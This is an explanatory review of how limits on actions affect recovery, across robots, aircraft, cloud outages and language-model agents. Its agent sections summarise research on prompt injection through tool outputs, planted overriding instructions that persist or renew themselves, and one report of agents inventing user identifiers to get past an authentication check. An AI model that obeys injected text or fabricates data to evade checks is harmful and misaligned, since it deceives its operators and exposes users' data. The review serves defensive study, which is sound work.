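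Recovery can also disappear abruptly. *Learning Humanoid Standing-up Control across Diverse Postures* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a physical robot could stand up while its motors randomly lost some of their torque. The robot succeeded in all three attempts at a dropout ratio of 0.15 and in none of three at 0.2. A few successful tests near the normal limit therefore give little indication of how close the robot is to failure.

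### Clipping a policy after training

Clipping a policy means capping the size of its actions without retraining it. Clipping has no effect from starting states where the policy would never request an action above the cap. Gross and colleagues used this to estimate their pendulum's region of attraction as the set of starting states from which the regulator's requested torque always stays within the limit. From other starting states, clipping can make a policy fail even though recovery is still possible.

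One reason is that a clipped policy may brake too late. Suppose a vehicle approaches a wall at 20 metres per second and can brake at 4 metres per second squared. It needs 50 metres to stop, so a policy rewarded for speed may learn to start braking at about that distance. If the developers later halve the braking limit, the vehicle needs 100 metres. From 120 metres away it could still stop in time, but the clipped policy doesn't start braking until 50 metres, and the vehicle hits the wall at 14 metres per second. The start at 120 metres is in the recoverable set but no longer in the policy's region of attraction.

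Clipping can also change what an action does, not just its strength. A two-wheeled robot turns right when its left wheel runs at a speed of 10 and its right wheel at 8. If each wheel's speed is capped at 6, both run at 6 and the robot goes straight. Scaling both speeds down in the same proportion would preserve the turn.

A third problem affects policies that receive their own previous action as an input, such as those of Chen, Huang and their colleagues. If a new cap reduces the torque, the previous command no longer has the effect it had in training. The purchasing agent's running total misled it in a similar way.

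Clipping a policy's actions during training does not necessarily train it to stay within the limit. Shukla, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Catch It All!*, trained a humanoid to catch thrown objects with wrist torque limits as low as 5 newton metres. They report that simple clipping produced policies that output torque commands above the hardware limit. This makes sense because a simulator that clips at 5 newton metres gives the same result for a command of 6 as for one of 60, so training does not discourage the excess unless the reward penalises it.

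### Retraining under the cap

Retraining can teach the vehicle to brake 100 metres from the wall, so that it can again recover from 120 metres. Retraining can't help a vehicle that starts 80 metres away, because no policy can stop it in time under the lower limit. At best, retraining extends the region of attraction to the edge of the smaller recoverable set.

A learned controller may fall well short of what its action limits physically allow. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) describes an experiment by Abdolhosseini in which policies were trained to walk with torque limits between 0.6 and 1.6 times the default. Lower limits made training more likely to settle on a poor way of moving, and below some threshold the simulated character never walked. That failure doesn't prove walking was impossible at those limits, because a weak robot has to discover a precise movement by trial and error, while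 a strong one can succeed clumsily and improve from there.

Many researchers therefore start with loose limits and tighten them. Poddar, McCrory and colleagues first gave a humanoid ten times its real torque and gradually reduced this to the hardware limit (*Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery*, 2026). The final policy stood up from varied positions in 93.4 per cent of 10,000 simulated trials. In a second simulator, it recovered from every starting position when it was not pushed. With a push of 200 newtons, it still recovered in more than half of the trials that began with the robot standing or squatting. When the robot began sitting or lying on its back, the policy recovered from pushes above 100 newtons in fewer than a quarter of trials.

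A version trained without gradually tightening torque limits never got up from the ground. However, it also lacked the rewards and training information about balance, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the torque schedule. *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots* (2025) gives stronger evidence for starting with loose limits. Its policy failed to learn the task when strict penalties and limits on its movements applied from the start, but succeeded when they were introduced in a second stage of training.

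Action limits do not always need to be tightened gradually during training. Huang and colleagues limited how far each joint's target could lie from its current position, which indirectly limits the torque. The robot learned to stand up whether the limit was tight from the start or tightened during training. The fixed limit produced less natural movements and used more energy under disturbances, but the success rate remained high. A moderate limit improved the policy for this task, since without any limit the robot learned to stand with violent movements that would be impractical on real hardware.

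The disturbances used in training should also be weak enough for the capped actions to resist. *FALCON* (2025) uses a humanoid's joint torque limits to calculate the largest force its arms can resist in each direction, and keeps the training forces within that range. Otherwise, much of the training might consist of pushes that no policy could withstand.

These studies show that policies can learn to recover under realistic limits, but they don't measure how much retraining improves recovery after a limit is lowered. To measure that, researchers would need to lower one robot's torque limit in steps and compare the original policy, with its actions clipped to each new limit, with a retrained policy under the same attacks. They would also need to estimate which states the robot can recover from at each limit, to tell whether a policy failed because it was poorly trained or because recovery was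 impossible.

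## Experiments with language-model agents under limited actions

Developers usually give a language-model agent an action budget, such as a maximum number of tool calls, turns or changes to a shopping cart. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 are relevant to whether such limits preserve the agent's ability to recover from an attack, but each addresses only part of the question.

### A guardrail that looks several steps ahead

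Pandya and colleagues, who presented their work at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, tested recovery most directly. They trained a guardrail, a second model that watches an agent and overrides its actions near danger. To judge a single action, the guardrail uses

Q = min(ℓ₊, V₊),

where ℓ₊ is the margin to failure right after the action and V₊ is the smallest margin that occurs from then on under the best possible policy. If Q is positive, the agent's action goes ahead. Otherwise the fallback policy replaces it with the action that has the highest Q. One learned function therefore provides both the monitor and the fallback.

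In the driving task, a language model reads a description of a car's surroundings and chooses to steer left, steer right or go straight on. The car always travels at 10 metres per second, and each choice lasts half a second. A steering cap prevents the car from turning more tightly than a circle with a radius of 12 metres. At the scale used in the prompts, the road has two round obstacles, each with a radius of 10 metres. The car fails if it touches an obstacle or leaves the road.

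Suppose that the car is heading for the middle of an obstacle whose edge is e metres away. At full steering, it clears the obstacle only if

√((e + 10)² + 12²) ≥ 12 + 10,

so e must be at least 8.4 metres. From 10 metres away, the car can still get past with 1.3 metres to spare. If it goes straight on for one more step, it will be 5 metres away, and even full steering would then take it 2.8 metres into the obstacle. For going straight on, Q is therefore min(5, −2.8) = −2.8, and the guardrail should intervene while the car is still 10 metres away. If the cap only allowed a turning radius of 24 metres, the car would have to start turning 14.1 metres from the obstacle.

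To approximate Q from text, Pandya and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model with about a billion parameters, by repeatedly moving its estimate of Q towards

(1 − γ)·ℓ₊ + γ·min(ℓ₊, largest Q available at the next step),

with γ = 0.99. The discount γ makes the repeated updates converge. For driving, they also included the distance to the finish line, so that the policy would learn to reach it as well as avoid crashes. The training took 66 hours on one graphics card.

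The table shows results for models that steered the car throughout. In the remaining runs, the car neither failed nor reached the goal.

| Controller | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with full information about the car's state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Trained to copy the full-information controller's choices | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| The guardrail's fallback policy, reading text only | 77.3% | 18.8% |
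| Trained on another language model's safety judgments | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, no extra training | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o, no extra training | 31.7% | 68.2% |

The simulated car moves deterministically, so every success proves that the starting state was recoverable. At least 85.2 per cent of the starting states were therefore recoverable under the steering limit. If all controllers faced the same starting states, the text-based policy failed on at least 7.9 per cent of them because of its own mistakes, not the limit. The monitor flagged only 56 per cent of the actions after which the fallback could not keep the car safe.

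The experiment by Pandya and colleagues measures whether an agent can avoid failure under a fixed cap on its actions. It included no attack on the car, and they did not vary the car's turning radius.

### Why a stop button did not raise the success rate

Many guardrails can only block an action. For comparison, Pandya and colleagues trained their own version of LlamaGuard, a safety classifier, to predict whether the next driving action would cause a failure. When it predicted a failure, it stopped the agent. They tested the classifier with base models of increasing size.

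This monitor had the lowest failure rate, but only because stopping ended the simulation before the crash. It did not raise the success rate, since a car that stops on the road never reaches the goal.

Pandya and colleagues then replaced the stop command with a fallback policy. One policy they tried had reached the goal in 81.9 per cent of runs when it steered throughout, but it hardly improved on the base models when the monitor controlled its activation. The monitor had learned only to predict whether the next action would cause a crash. In the example above, it would allow the car to go straight on at 10 metres and reject that action at 5 metres, when no policy could prevent the collision. The fallback had a large region of attraction, but the monitor activated it only after the car had left that region.

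*The Verifier Tax* (2026) reports that a safety layer for agents handling customer requests blocked up to 94 per cent of actions that broke the rules, but that in most settings the agents reached their goal safely in fewer than 5 per cent of cases. After a block, they found an acceptable way to continue in at most 21 per cent of cases, and almost never in complex retail tasks. Some invented user identifiers to get past an authentication check. Recovery here means finishing the task within the rules, which is easier than repairing damage. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) finds that most work on enforcement assumes that blocking unsafe actions one by one is enough, and recommends that the system produce a new safe plan instead.

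Having to act through someone else can also limit an agent's influence. In another driving test, Pandya and colleagues' guardrail could only advise a simulated driver, played by a second language model. They gave the guardrail the correct steering choice, so it only had to persuade the driver. When it advised at every step, the car reached the goal in 84.9 per cent of runs with an ordinary driver, but in only 53.3 per cent with a driver who followed advice if it sounded urgent and otherwise did something else. The car's turning radius was the same in both cases, so judging an adviser by the limit on the physical action can greatly overestimate what it can correct.

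### Five removals from a shopping cart

In Pandya and colleagues' shopping task, one can calculate the recoverable set exactly. The agent must bring a cart of up to ten items within a $50 budget before checkout, and it can remove at most five items. A cart above $50 is outside the safe set, but it is recoverable if removing its five most expensive items brings the total to $50 or less.

A cart holds items at 30, 25, 20, 15, 12, 10, 6 and 5 dollars, which total 123 dollars. Removing the two most expensive items leaves 68 dollars, which is too much, so the agent must remove three, which leaves 48 dollars. If an attacker adds an item for 18 dollars, three removals leave at least 66 dollars, and the agent needs a fourth. The table shows the lowest total the agent can reach with each number of removals, for this attack and two others.

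| Removals allowed | Original cart | One $18 item added | Three $10 items added | One $1,000 item added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 123 | 141 | 153 | 1,123 |
| 1 | 93 | 111 | 123 | 123 |
| 2 | 68 | 86 | 98 | 93 |
| 3 | 48 | 66 | 78 | 68 |
| 4 | 33 | 48 | 63 | 48 |
| 5 | 21 | 33 | 51 | 33 |

An attacker who adds 30 dollars' worth of small items defeats an agent limited to five removals, but an attacker who adds a single 1,000-dollar item does not. Because the limit counts removals, the attacker gains most by spreading the damage over many items. If the agent could instead remove at most 30 dollars' worth of items per step, the expensive item would be harder to undo.

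These additions are external perturbations, but a hijack would also use up some of the agent's own removals. If an attacker adds the 18-dollar item and then tricks the agent into removing the two cheapest items, the three remaining removals can only bring the total down to 55 dollars.

A poor policy can fail even when the cart is recoverable. Removing the five cheapest items from the original cart leaves a total of 75 dollars. In the run that Pandya and colleagues illustrate, Llama-3.1-8B made this kind of mistake and left expensive items in the cart. Their guardrail and GPT-4o both removed the right five items, and GPT-4o started with the most expensive. The order does not affect the final total, but it matters if the agent loses some of its removals. Removing the most expensive items first brings the original cart's total below 50 dollars after three steps, so an interruption after that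 does no harm.

The guardrail and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of eight starting carts. Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-1B succeeded with five, and Llama-3.2-3B with four. With so few carts, the difference between seven and five could easily be chance. It is also unclear from the scores whether the eighth cart was recoverable, although adding up its prices would settle this. If all eight carts were recoverable, a simple program that always removes the most expensive item would have outscored every model.

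Pandya and colleagues kept the limit at five and included no attacker. Their test does measure recovery, and an experimenter could easily extend it by varying the number of removals and letting an attacker add items. The experimenter would know exactly which carts are recoverable, so the cause of every failure would be clear.

### Budgets that leave too few checks

A limit can also cause harm by restricting what an agent finds out before it acts. *Safe Under Budget?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested this with a 7-billion-parameter language model. The model worked on simulated websites that always respond the same way to the same action. Some tasks came with rules, some were ambiguous, and some required the agent to verify facts first. The experiment varied how many checks the agent could make.

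With too few checks, the agent sometimes completed a task that had lasting effects without first collecting the required evidence. This was clearest when the budget allowed some of the checks but not all. Suppose an agent must confirm a purchase, its date and the absence of an earlier refund before it pays a customer back. If it can make only two checks, it can still issue the refund without knowing the third fact. The budget limits the checks but not the refund, which is the only action here that can do damage.

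The study also tested a gate that blocks any action with side effects until the agent has the necessary evidence. The gate reduced unsafe completions, but with tight budgets the agent often declined to act. That tradeoff is good when nothing has gone wrong yet, but not while damage is spreading.

How an agent uses its checks matters as well as how many it has. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026), agents inherited notes from earlier work and could verify two of them. The agents checked where a constraint came from in only 20 to 23 per cent of episodes when a note stated it as settled, but in 67 to 73 per cent when the experimenters removed that statement. If the constraint had been replaced, the agents followed the outdated version in about three out of four decisions. An attacker who can write to an agent's memory might exploit this habit, but the experiments did not include such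 an attacker.

An agent can adapt to a lower limit only if it has information about it. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) describes a search task with a small budget of tool calls, in which an ordinary agent failed because it searched exhaustively. An agent that tracked its remaining budget chose more precise queries and solved the task. The ordinary agent resembles the vehicle that brakes too late after its braking power is cut. Unlike the vehicle's controller, a language model may be able to change its strategy without retraining if its prompt includes the number of steps left.

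None of these three studies included an attacker or measured recovery from damage. *Safe Under Budget?* and the study of tool budgets varied the limit, while the study of outdated constraints kept it at two checks and changed how the agent used them.

### Turn limits after a prompt injection

In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, Rashidi (2026) tested attacks on GPT-4o-mini in 20 scenarios, with limits of three, five and seven turns. The attack was a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in text that the agent reads, in this case the output of a tool. It succeeded if the agent used a tool to do what the attacker wanted, such as sending data to the attacker's address.

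| Position of the injected text | Limit of 3 turns | Limit of 5 turns | Limit of 7 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tool's output | 60% | 60% | 65% |
| Second tool's output | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Third tool's output | 10% | 10% | 10% |

An overview chart in the paper gives 10 per cent for the first position under the three-turn limit, but the detailed results and the text both give 60 per cent.

Rashidi concludes that the turn limit is not a security control in this setting. That conclusion may not extend to other settings, because the limits hardly restricted attackers or users. A typical successful attack took two steps, one to read the instruction and one to obey it, and no task needed more than three tools. A limit prevents an attack only if it is shorter than the attack, and a one-turn limit would also have prevented most useful work. With 20 scenarios per condition, the experiment could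 also have missed a moderate effect. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the 60 per cent figure runs from 39 to 78 per cent.

Attacks were less successful at later positions, largely because the agent often finished before it reached the injected text. Claude Haiku 4.5, tested only with the five-turn limit, never carried out the attack. When the injected text was in the first tool's output, the model called no tools in nine of the 20 scenarios, so it did not see the text in those.

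The experiment did not measure whether the agent could undo its action. Extra turns would not help once an email has reached the attacker, but they could let the agent reverse a changed permission. A turn limit might therefore allow the attack but prevent the repair. This would happen with a limit of three or four turns if the agent needed two turns to read and obey an instruction and three more to notice and reverse the change.

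The best moment to intervene depends on when the agent decides to obey the injected text. In *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) replayed each attack up to the point where the agent read that text, then continued from there many times. For an agent based on the model Qwen3 that acted without written reasoning, the state at that point accounted for 91 per cent of the variance in whether the attack succeeded. When the agent reasoned first, the share fell to 62 per cent, and the decision formed gradually during the reasoning.

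A monitor that follows the reasoning may therefore have time to step in before any damage occurs. The same variability makes single tests unreliable. For reasoning agents, a second run contradicted the first in up to 35 per cent of cases. Jia and colleagues included an attacker but did not vary a limit on actions or measure repair.

### Starting from damage that has already happened

*Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang et al., 2026) presents BackBench, a benchmark of 50 tasks on a simulated Linux desktop. Each task begins after something has gone wrong, the point at which most safety tests end. In one, an agent has posted a spreadsheet of confidential employee data in a public chat channel and has to delete the message, check who has access to the file and share it with the right people. Other tasks involve lost files or malicious programs that are still running.

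Each starting state appears twice, once with a limit of 15 steps and once with 50, and the prompt tells the agent which limit applies. This design is close to ideal for measuring how a step limit changes which states the agent can recover from. But Li and colleagues had people choose the better of two recovery attempts instead of counting how many states the agent repaired, so the results show how the methods compare but not whether either succeeded.

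One experiment compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone with two versions that wrote ten recovery plans and selected one. In the better version, a small model trained on 1,130 human comparisons chose the plan. People preferred this version's recovery attempts to those of the unaided model 67 per cent of the time. The advantage was clearest with 15 steps. This makes sense because an agent with 50 steps can recover from a bad start, while one with 15 may not have enough steps left.

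The result suggests that planning can partly make up for a tight budget. It does not show that 15 steps were enough. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some harms are irreversible or can be repaired only with resources that the agent lacks. For example, deleting the message does not make its readers forget the data. They also assume that another system has already detected the harm, and no attacker interferes with the repair.

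Even people find recovery difficult to judge. When two people rated the same pair of plans, they agreed only slightly more than chance would predict (a Cohen's kappa of 0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement). Raters tended to prefer quick, focused repairs to thorough ones, so a preference score can favour a fast partial repair, whereas the theory requires the state to return to the safe set.

### Whether a manipulated model returns to its instructions

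Repairing the outside world is only half of recovery if the model still follows the attacker. In that case the model is the plant, and its developers or users have to bring it back with prompts. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Agent Identity Evals*, propose a way to measure this. They ask the agent a standard question before the attack, after it and after each corrective prompt, and measure how far each answer is from the original. If the attack moves the answer a distance d₀ from the original, and the distance after k corrections is dₖ, the recovery score is approximately

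Rₖ = max(0, 1 − dₖ/d₀).

If the attack moves the answer by 0.4 and the first correction reduces that distance to 0.1, the score is 0.75. The full recovery profile contains the score after each correction, along with measures of speed and stability. Plotting these scores would show how recovery depends on the number of corrections allowed.

In one test, GPT-4o-mini played an agent that protects private data. A misleading prompt told it to collect users' email addresses for a marketing campaign, and it then received either a vague or an explicit correction. The results are hard to interpret because the results table gives a score of 0 after three corrections, but according to the discussion, strong corrections restored the agent, and the agent planned well even when the score indicated failure.

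The formula may explain some of the confusion, because d₀ is small when the agent mostly resists the attack, and ordinary variation in wording can then produce a score of zero. An agent whose answer moves by 0.02 during the attack and is 0.03 away afterwards gets the same score as one that never recovers. The score also compares only what the agent writes about itself, so it can miss an agent that correctly describes its duty to protect data but has already sent the addresses.

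*Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* measures how long planted content affects a model when nobody tries to remove it. The experimenters planted content in Llama-3.1-8B, continued with unrelated conversation and tested the model again over ten turns. They ran each test ten times.

| Planted content | Affected at the start | Affected at turn 10 |
|---|---|---|
| False fact that the model knows to be wrong | 0% | 0% |
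| Style or sign-off phrase | 90% | 10% |
| Preference, such as always recommending one product | 100% | 100% |
| Instruction that overrides the original one | 100% | 100% |

The sign-off phrase behaves like a decaying mode of a linear system. The preferences and instructions behave like a mode that neither grows nor decays, so they persist until someone removes them. The pattern for false facts does not hold for every model, since two versions of Qwen2.5-coder kept repeating them. Some decay is also possible, because a result of ten out of ten runs is compatible with a true rate of 72 per cent.

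Asking the model to check itself helped little, because the check took place in the same contaminated conversation. Its effect ranged from a 45 per cent reduction in contaminated answers to a 14 per cent increase. Checking with a separate model call that did not include the contaminated conversation reduced them by 20 to 79 per cent on eight models, with a median of 36.5 per cent. Comparing answers with reference outputs from before the attack worked best, with a median reduction of 100 per cent, but it is only possible if someone saved such outputs.

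Contamination also spread between agents. In a chain of four agents, the share of contaminated results rose from 40 to 75 per cent. Checks against reference outputs at each handover stopped the spread completely. If each check uses a tool call, a tight limit on tool calls could prevent agents from running these checks.

An attacker can also stop an agent from forgetting injected text. *Zombie Agents* (2026) tested agents that keep only the most recent part of a conversation. Ordinary injected text quickly lost its effect once newer text pushed it out, but text that caused the agent to renew it remained effective. Waiting for an attack to fade is therefore not a reliable way to recover.

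### Which experiments combine a limit, an attack and recovery

None of these experiments varied a limit, included an attacker and measured recovery at the same time. Rashidi's comes close but ends with the harmful action. BackBench has two budgets and measures the quality of repairs, but nobody attacks the agent while it works.

| Experiment | Was the action limit varied? | Was there an attacker? | Did it measure recovery? |
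|---|---|---|---|
| Pandya and colleagues, driving | No, fixed turning radius | No | Yes, avoiding failure and reaching the goal |
| Pandya and colleagues, shopping | No, five removals | No | Yes, return to the budget |
| *Safe Under Budget?* | Yes, number of checks | No | No |
| *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* | No, two checks | No | No |
| *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* | Yes, number of tool calls | No | No |
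| Rashidi | Yes, 3, 5 or 7 turns | Yes | No |
| Jia and colleagues | No | Yes | No |
| Li and colleagues | Yes, 15 or 50 steps | No | Yes, by human preference |
| Perrier and Bennett | No | Yes, a misleading prompt | Yes, in the agent's answers |
| *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* | No | Yes, planted content | Yes, in the model's behaviour |
| *Zombie Agents* | No | Yes | Only whether the attack persists |

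## What deployed systems show about limits and recovery

Some aircraft accidents involved a limit on actions, a sudden disturbance and a failed recovery, a combination missing from the experiments with language-model agents. Nobody attacked these aircraft, but their flight recorders show how the controls reached their limits.

On 8 August 1993 a JAS 39 Gripen, a Swedish fighter built by Saab, crashed during a display over central Stockholm. The Gripen is aerodynamically unstable, so a computer must constantly correct its attitude, using the same control surfaces the pilot steers with. According to *Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993), by Sweden's accident investigation board, Statens haverikommission, the trouble began as the pilot rolled out of a slow turn at a height of 270 metres. He briefly pushed the stick fully to the right, and the aircraft rolled further than he expected. As he corrected, the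 control surfaces began moving at their maximum speed, and the aircraft responded later and later to the stick. It started to swing in both roll and pitch.

The pilot then pulled the stick back to level the aircraft. Because of the delay, the computer was pushing in the same direction, and the nose shot up. The correction needed to stop it grew faster than the control surfaces could move, then exceeded their maximum deflection. The pilot pushed the stick fully forward, but the aircraft stalled too low to recover. It had become uncontrollable about 2.5 seconds after the roll-out began. A warning that the controls were saturated came on too late for the pilot to respond. He ejected unhurt, and about 15 people on the ground reported injuries.

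Saab's engineers already knew that the aircraft could stall in this way. They considered the margin sufficient because they assumed that no pilot would steer so violently. Statens haverikommission found that pilots moved the stick less in the simulator than in similar real flights, so the simulator tests did not reflect how hard pilots steer in the air. It blamed an imbalance between the pilot's commands, the stick, the control software and the limits of the control surfaces. It also traced the 1989 crash of a Gripen prototype to faults in the control system.

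### Limits on speed and limits on size

The Gripen first reached a limit on how fast its control surfaces could move, then a limit on how far. A rate limit is dangerous because it delays the response. Suppose a pilot's commands swing from −40 to 40 degrees and back every 1.5 seconds, but the surface can move at only 60 degrees per second. It covers 45 degrees in each half cycle, so it swings between −22.5 and 22.5. It keeps moving until the falling command meets it, so it turns back 0.23 seconds after the command peaks. If the pilot doubles the commands, the surface moves no further, but the delay grows to 0.31 seconds. A pilot who pulls harder because the aircraft is slow to respond therefore makes the delay longer. According to an analysis quoted in National Academies Press' *Varieties of Aircraft-Pilot Coupling Experience*, the Gripen's delay in pitch rose from under 100 milliseconds to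 around 800.

On 25 April 1992, a YF-22, a prototype of the American F-22 fighter, crashed after its tail surfaces and engine nozzles reached their rate limits but not their deflection limits. The pilot had raised the landing gear during a low pass while the system that steers the nozzles was still on, contrary to the test procedures. This made the pitch controls much more sensitive than they should have been at low speed. At a height of about 40 feet the aircraft began to pitch up and down, and after four or five swings it hit the runway. The tail surfaces were moving at their limit of 60 degrees per second for almost all of the oscillation. The pilot survived, and investigators later failed to reproduce the oscillation in piloted simulators.

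In another case from the same study, a test team deliberately lowered a limit. The team wanted to know whether a pilot could still refuel an F-14 fighter in flight using a backup control system that cut the maximum speed of the tail surfaces from 35 to 10 degrees per second. The team approached the tanker in stages, and the aircraft's handling met the standard for the top rating until it was about five feet from the refuelling basket. On contact it pitched so violently that it ended up above the tanker's tail, banked at 90 degrees. Measurements from a later test with a similar result explain why. Just before contact, the pilot stopped following the tanker and aimed at the basket, and his stick movements tripled in size. Earlier tests of the lower limit on easier versions of the task had not revealed the problem.

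An aircraft can recover after its controls reach a limit. In 1993 a C-17 transport aircraft rolled from side to side on its landing approach, with its ailerons moving at their maximum speed. About 15 feet above the ground, the co-pilot began to steer against the pilot, and the crew stabilised the aircraft and climbed away. In 1994 a Boeing 777 on a test flight oscillated after touchdown, and its elevators reached both their rate and deflection limits. The oscillation stopped because the other pilot intervened and the nose wheel touched the runway. None of the first five test pilots to land the 777 had noticed a problem.

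| Aircraft | Limits reached | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| YF-22, 1992 | Rate | Hit the runway |
| C-17, 1993 | Rate | Stabilised and climbed away |
| Gripen, 1993 | Rate, then deflection | Stalled and crashed |
| Boeing 777, 1994 | Rate and deflection | Stayed on the runway |

In a stable aircraft, a pilot can often end an oscillation by letting go of the stick, because the errors then fade by themselves. Letting go is equivalent to pressing an AI agent's stop button. In an unstable aircraft, the computer must keep correcting after the pilot lets go, and it can do so only if the control surfaces can still move faster and farther.

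Saab solved the Gripen's problem by adding a limit. According to FlightGlobal, new software restricted the effect of the stick whenever the control surfaces approached their maximum speed, which reserved part of their movement for stabilising the aircraft. The surfaces did not change, so the recoverable set stayed the same, but the region of attraction grew. A developer could do something similar for an AI agent with 100 tool calls by reserving 20 of them for undoing mistakes, so that ordinary work or a hijacker could use only 80.

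### Stein's argument

In his lecture *Respect the Unstable*, Stein (1989) gave the general reason for such accidents: if deviations in a system grow unless corrected, and the control action is limited, the system can recover only from small enough deviations, however good the controller is. In the published version, Stein (2003) adds that this holds for limits on how fast the control action can change as well as on its size.

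The database shows how the two compare. Suppose that errors spread at the rate a, that there is no outside fault, and that the agent starts with no repairs under way. If it can increase its repair rate by at most r per hour each hour, with no other limit, it can recover only from

x < br/a².

If a = 0.5 per hour, b = 1 and the repair rate can rise by at most 500 repairs per hour each hour, the recovery limit is 2,000 wrong records. If errors spread ten times as fast, it falls to 20, a hundredth as many. Under a cap on size, the recovery limit is bū/a, which would fall only to a tenth. Rate limits are therefore especially harmful in systems where errors grow quickly.

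Stein's main example was the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings and an unstable mode that doubles in size about every 0.12 seconds. In his simulations with a rate limit, the aircraft followed small commands but overshot them by about 100 per cent. Slightly larger commands hit the rate limit, and commands only a little larger than those made the aircraft diverge. He concluded that engineers must restrict what operators can request and check that the worst outside disturbances leave the plant inside its region of attraction.

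The real X-29 completed 374 test flights without incident, although it needed an exemption from the usual stability standards. A plant can therefore operate for years close to a boundary that the theory proves must exist. Stein writes in his notes that the YF-22 was nearly lost, whereas the National Academies study describes it as destroyed.

### Services that stay overloaded

Computer services can fail in a similar way when they lack spare capacity. Suppose a server can handle 100 requests per second and normally receives 80. If a request gets no answer in time, the user's program sends it again, for up to three attempts. A brief fault creates a backlog, and every request starts to time out. The server now receives 240 requests per second and spends its time on requests that users' programs have stopped waiting for. The overload continues after the fault ends, and stops only if operators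 cut the original requests to about 33 per second or add enough servers. A server with a capacity of 250 requests per second would have recovered by itself.

Engineers call this a metastable failure. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) examines 22 such failures at 11 organisations, found by searching hundreds of public incident reports. It attributes at least four of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS) over a decade to this mechanism. Repeated requests sustained more than half of the 22 failures, and in more than 55 per cent of cases engineers directly reduced the load to recover. Outages of four to ten hours were the most common, and one lasted over three days. Some cases are only plausibly metastable, because the reports did not explain clearly what kept the overload going.

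In their model, whether a service falls into this state depends on how close it already is to its tipping point, how strong the disturbance is and how long it lasts. Operators often run services close to that point on purpose, because spare capacity costs money. For example, a database that handles 300 requests per second can support a service that receives 3,000 if a cache answers 90 per cent of them. If the cache fails, the database receives ten times what it can handle.

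An outage in October 2025 shows several effects of limits. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), a fault in an automated system deleted the network address of a central database service, and engineers restored the address after about two and a half hours. The program that manages AWS's physical servers then had to renew its connection with each one. There were so many servers that attempts expired before they finished, and each expired attempt added more work to the queue. Engineers had no established procedure for this. They limited incoming work and restarted parts of the system, which cleared the queues and let the program reconnect to every server about three hours after the address was restored. Because of further backlogs, launches of new virtual machines took another eight hours to recover fully.

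Automatic repairs also made matters worse. AWS's data-warehouse service, Redshift, tried to replace machines whose credentials had expired, but it couldn't start new ones. The half-finished replacements left some customers' clusters unusable, and operators restored the last of them more than 25 hours after the database service had returned. Elsewhere, misleading test results caused a monitoring system to keep taking working equipment out of service until engineers switched off its automatic response.

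AWS is now adding a limit on how much capacity one load balancer, a system that spreads traffic across servers, can remove in such an event. This is a good use of a cap because it limits the damage from a false reading, but the system will respond more slowly when a large amount of equipment really is broken.

These cases show that the mechanism occurs, but not how often a service under the same limits recovers. AWS commits to publishing a summary when an outage has broad and significant effects on customers. Outsiders will probably never read about an overload that a service clears by itself in two minutes. Four in 15 is therefore a share of major outages, not the chance that an overloaded service fails to recover. Aviation records are somewhat better, because test programmes also document near misses like those of the C-17 and the 777.

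### How developers limit agents in 2026

Providers of AI agents offer limits on steps, time, tokens, money and permissions. Developers using Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, the Agent SDK, can cap the number of turns (rounds of tool use) or the cost in dollars. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* lists no limit as the default for either, but recommends a budget for agents in production. A developer's blog post, Barking Iguana's *Putting Brakes on an Autonomous Agent*, gives the defaults for AgentCore, a ready-made loop for running agents that Amazon sells.

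| Provider | What is limited | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Turns | No limit |
| Anthropic | Cost | No limit |
| Anthropic | Tools that no rule allows in advance | Developer's program must approve them |
| Amazon, according to Barking Iguana | Rounds of reasoning and action | 75 |
| Amazon, according to Barking Iguana | Time | One hour |
| Amazon, according to Barking Iguana | Tokens | No limit |

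The first two and the last three of these are budgets, and approval restricts which actions are possible, so none of them is a cap as the theorems use the term.

When an agent built with Anthropic's toolkit reaches its turn or cost limit, the run ends and the developer's program receives an error that names the limit. Spending by helper agents counts towards the cost limit, and the software stops any still running in the background. In OpenAI's toolkit, according to a copy of its documentation on Tessl, exceeding the turn limit also produces an error. Qoder, which makes a coding agent, advises developers to look for loops or blocked tools before they raise the limit. Refusing permission has a milder effect, because the agent is told of the refusal and usually tries another approach.

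An error message reports that the agent has stopped but does not repair the system it was changing. In Anthropic's example, an agent runs a program's tests in its first turn, reads the relevant files in its second and edits one in its third. A limit of two turns would stop it before the edit and do no harm. But suppose an agent has to rename a function in twelve files and edits four per turn. If the same limit stops it after eight files, a program that worked before no longer runs. A dollar limit makes the stopping point harder to predict, because some turns cost much more than others.

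The turn limit also may not cover a whole session. If a new message is waiting when an agent reaches the limit, Anthropic's software starts a new turn and restarts the count. This may let an agent finish a repair, but outsiders who can send messages to a hijacked agent can also give it more steps this way.

AWS's developer guidance, *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs*, recommends separate budgets for each cycle, task and day. It places them outside the agent's loop so that a manipulated prompt cannot switch them off. It also recommends slowing the agent down as a budget runs low, before stopping it. This helps control costs but can hinder recovery, because a long incident may use up most of the day's budget and slow the agent down while errors are still spreading. An attacker could cause this deliberately by first giving the agent expensive, useless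 work.

### Agents that stop halfway

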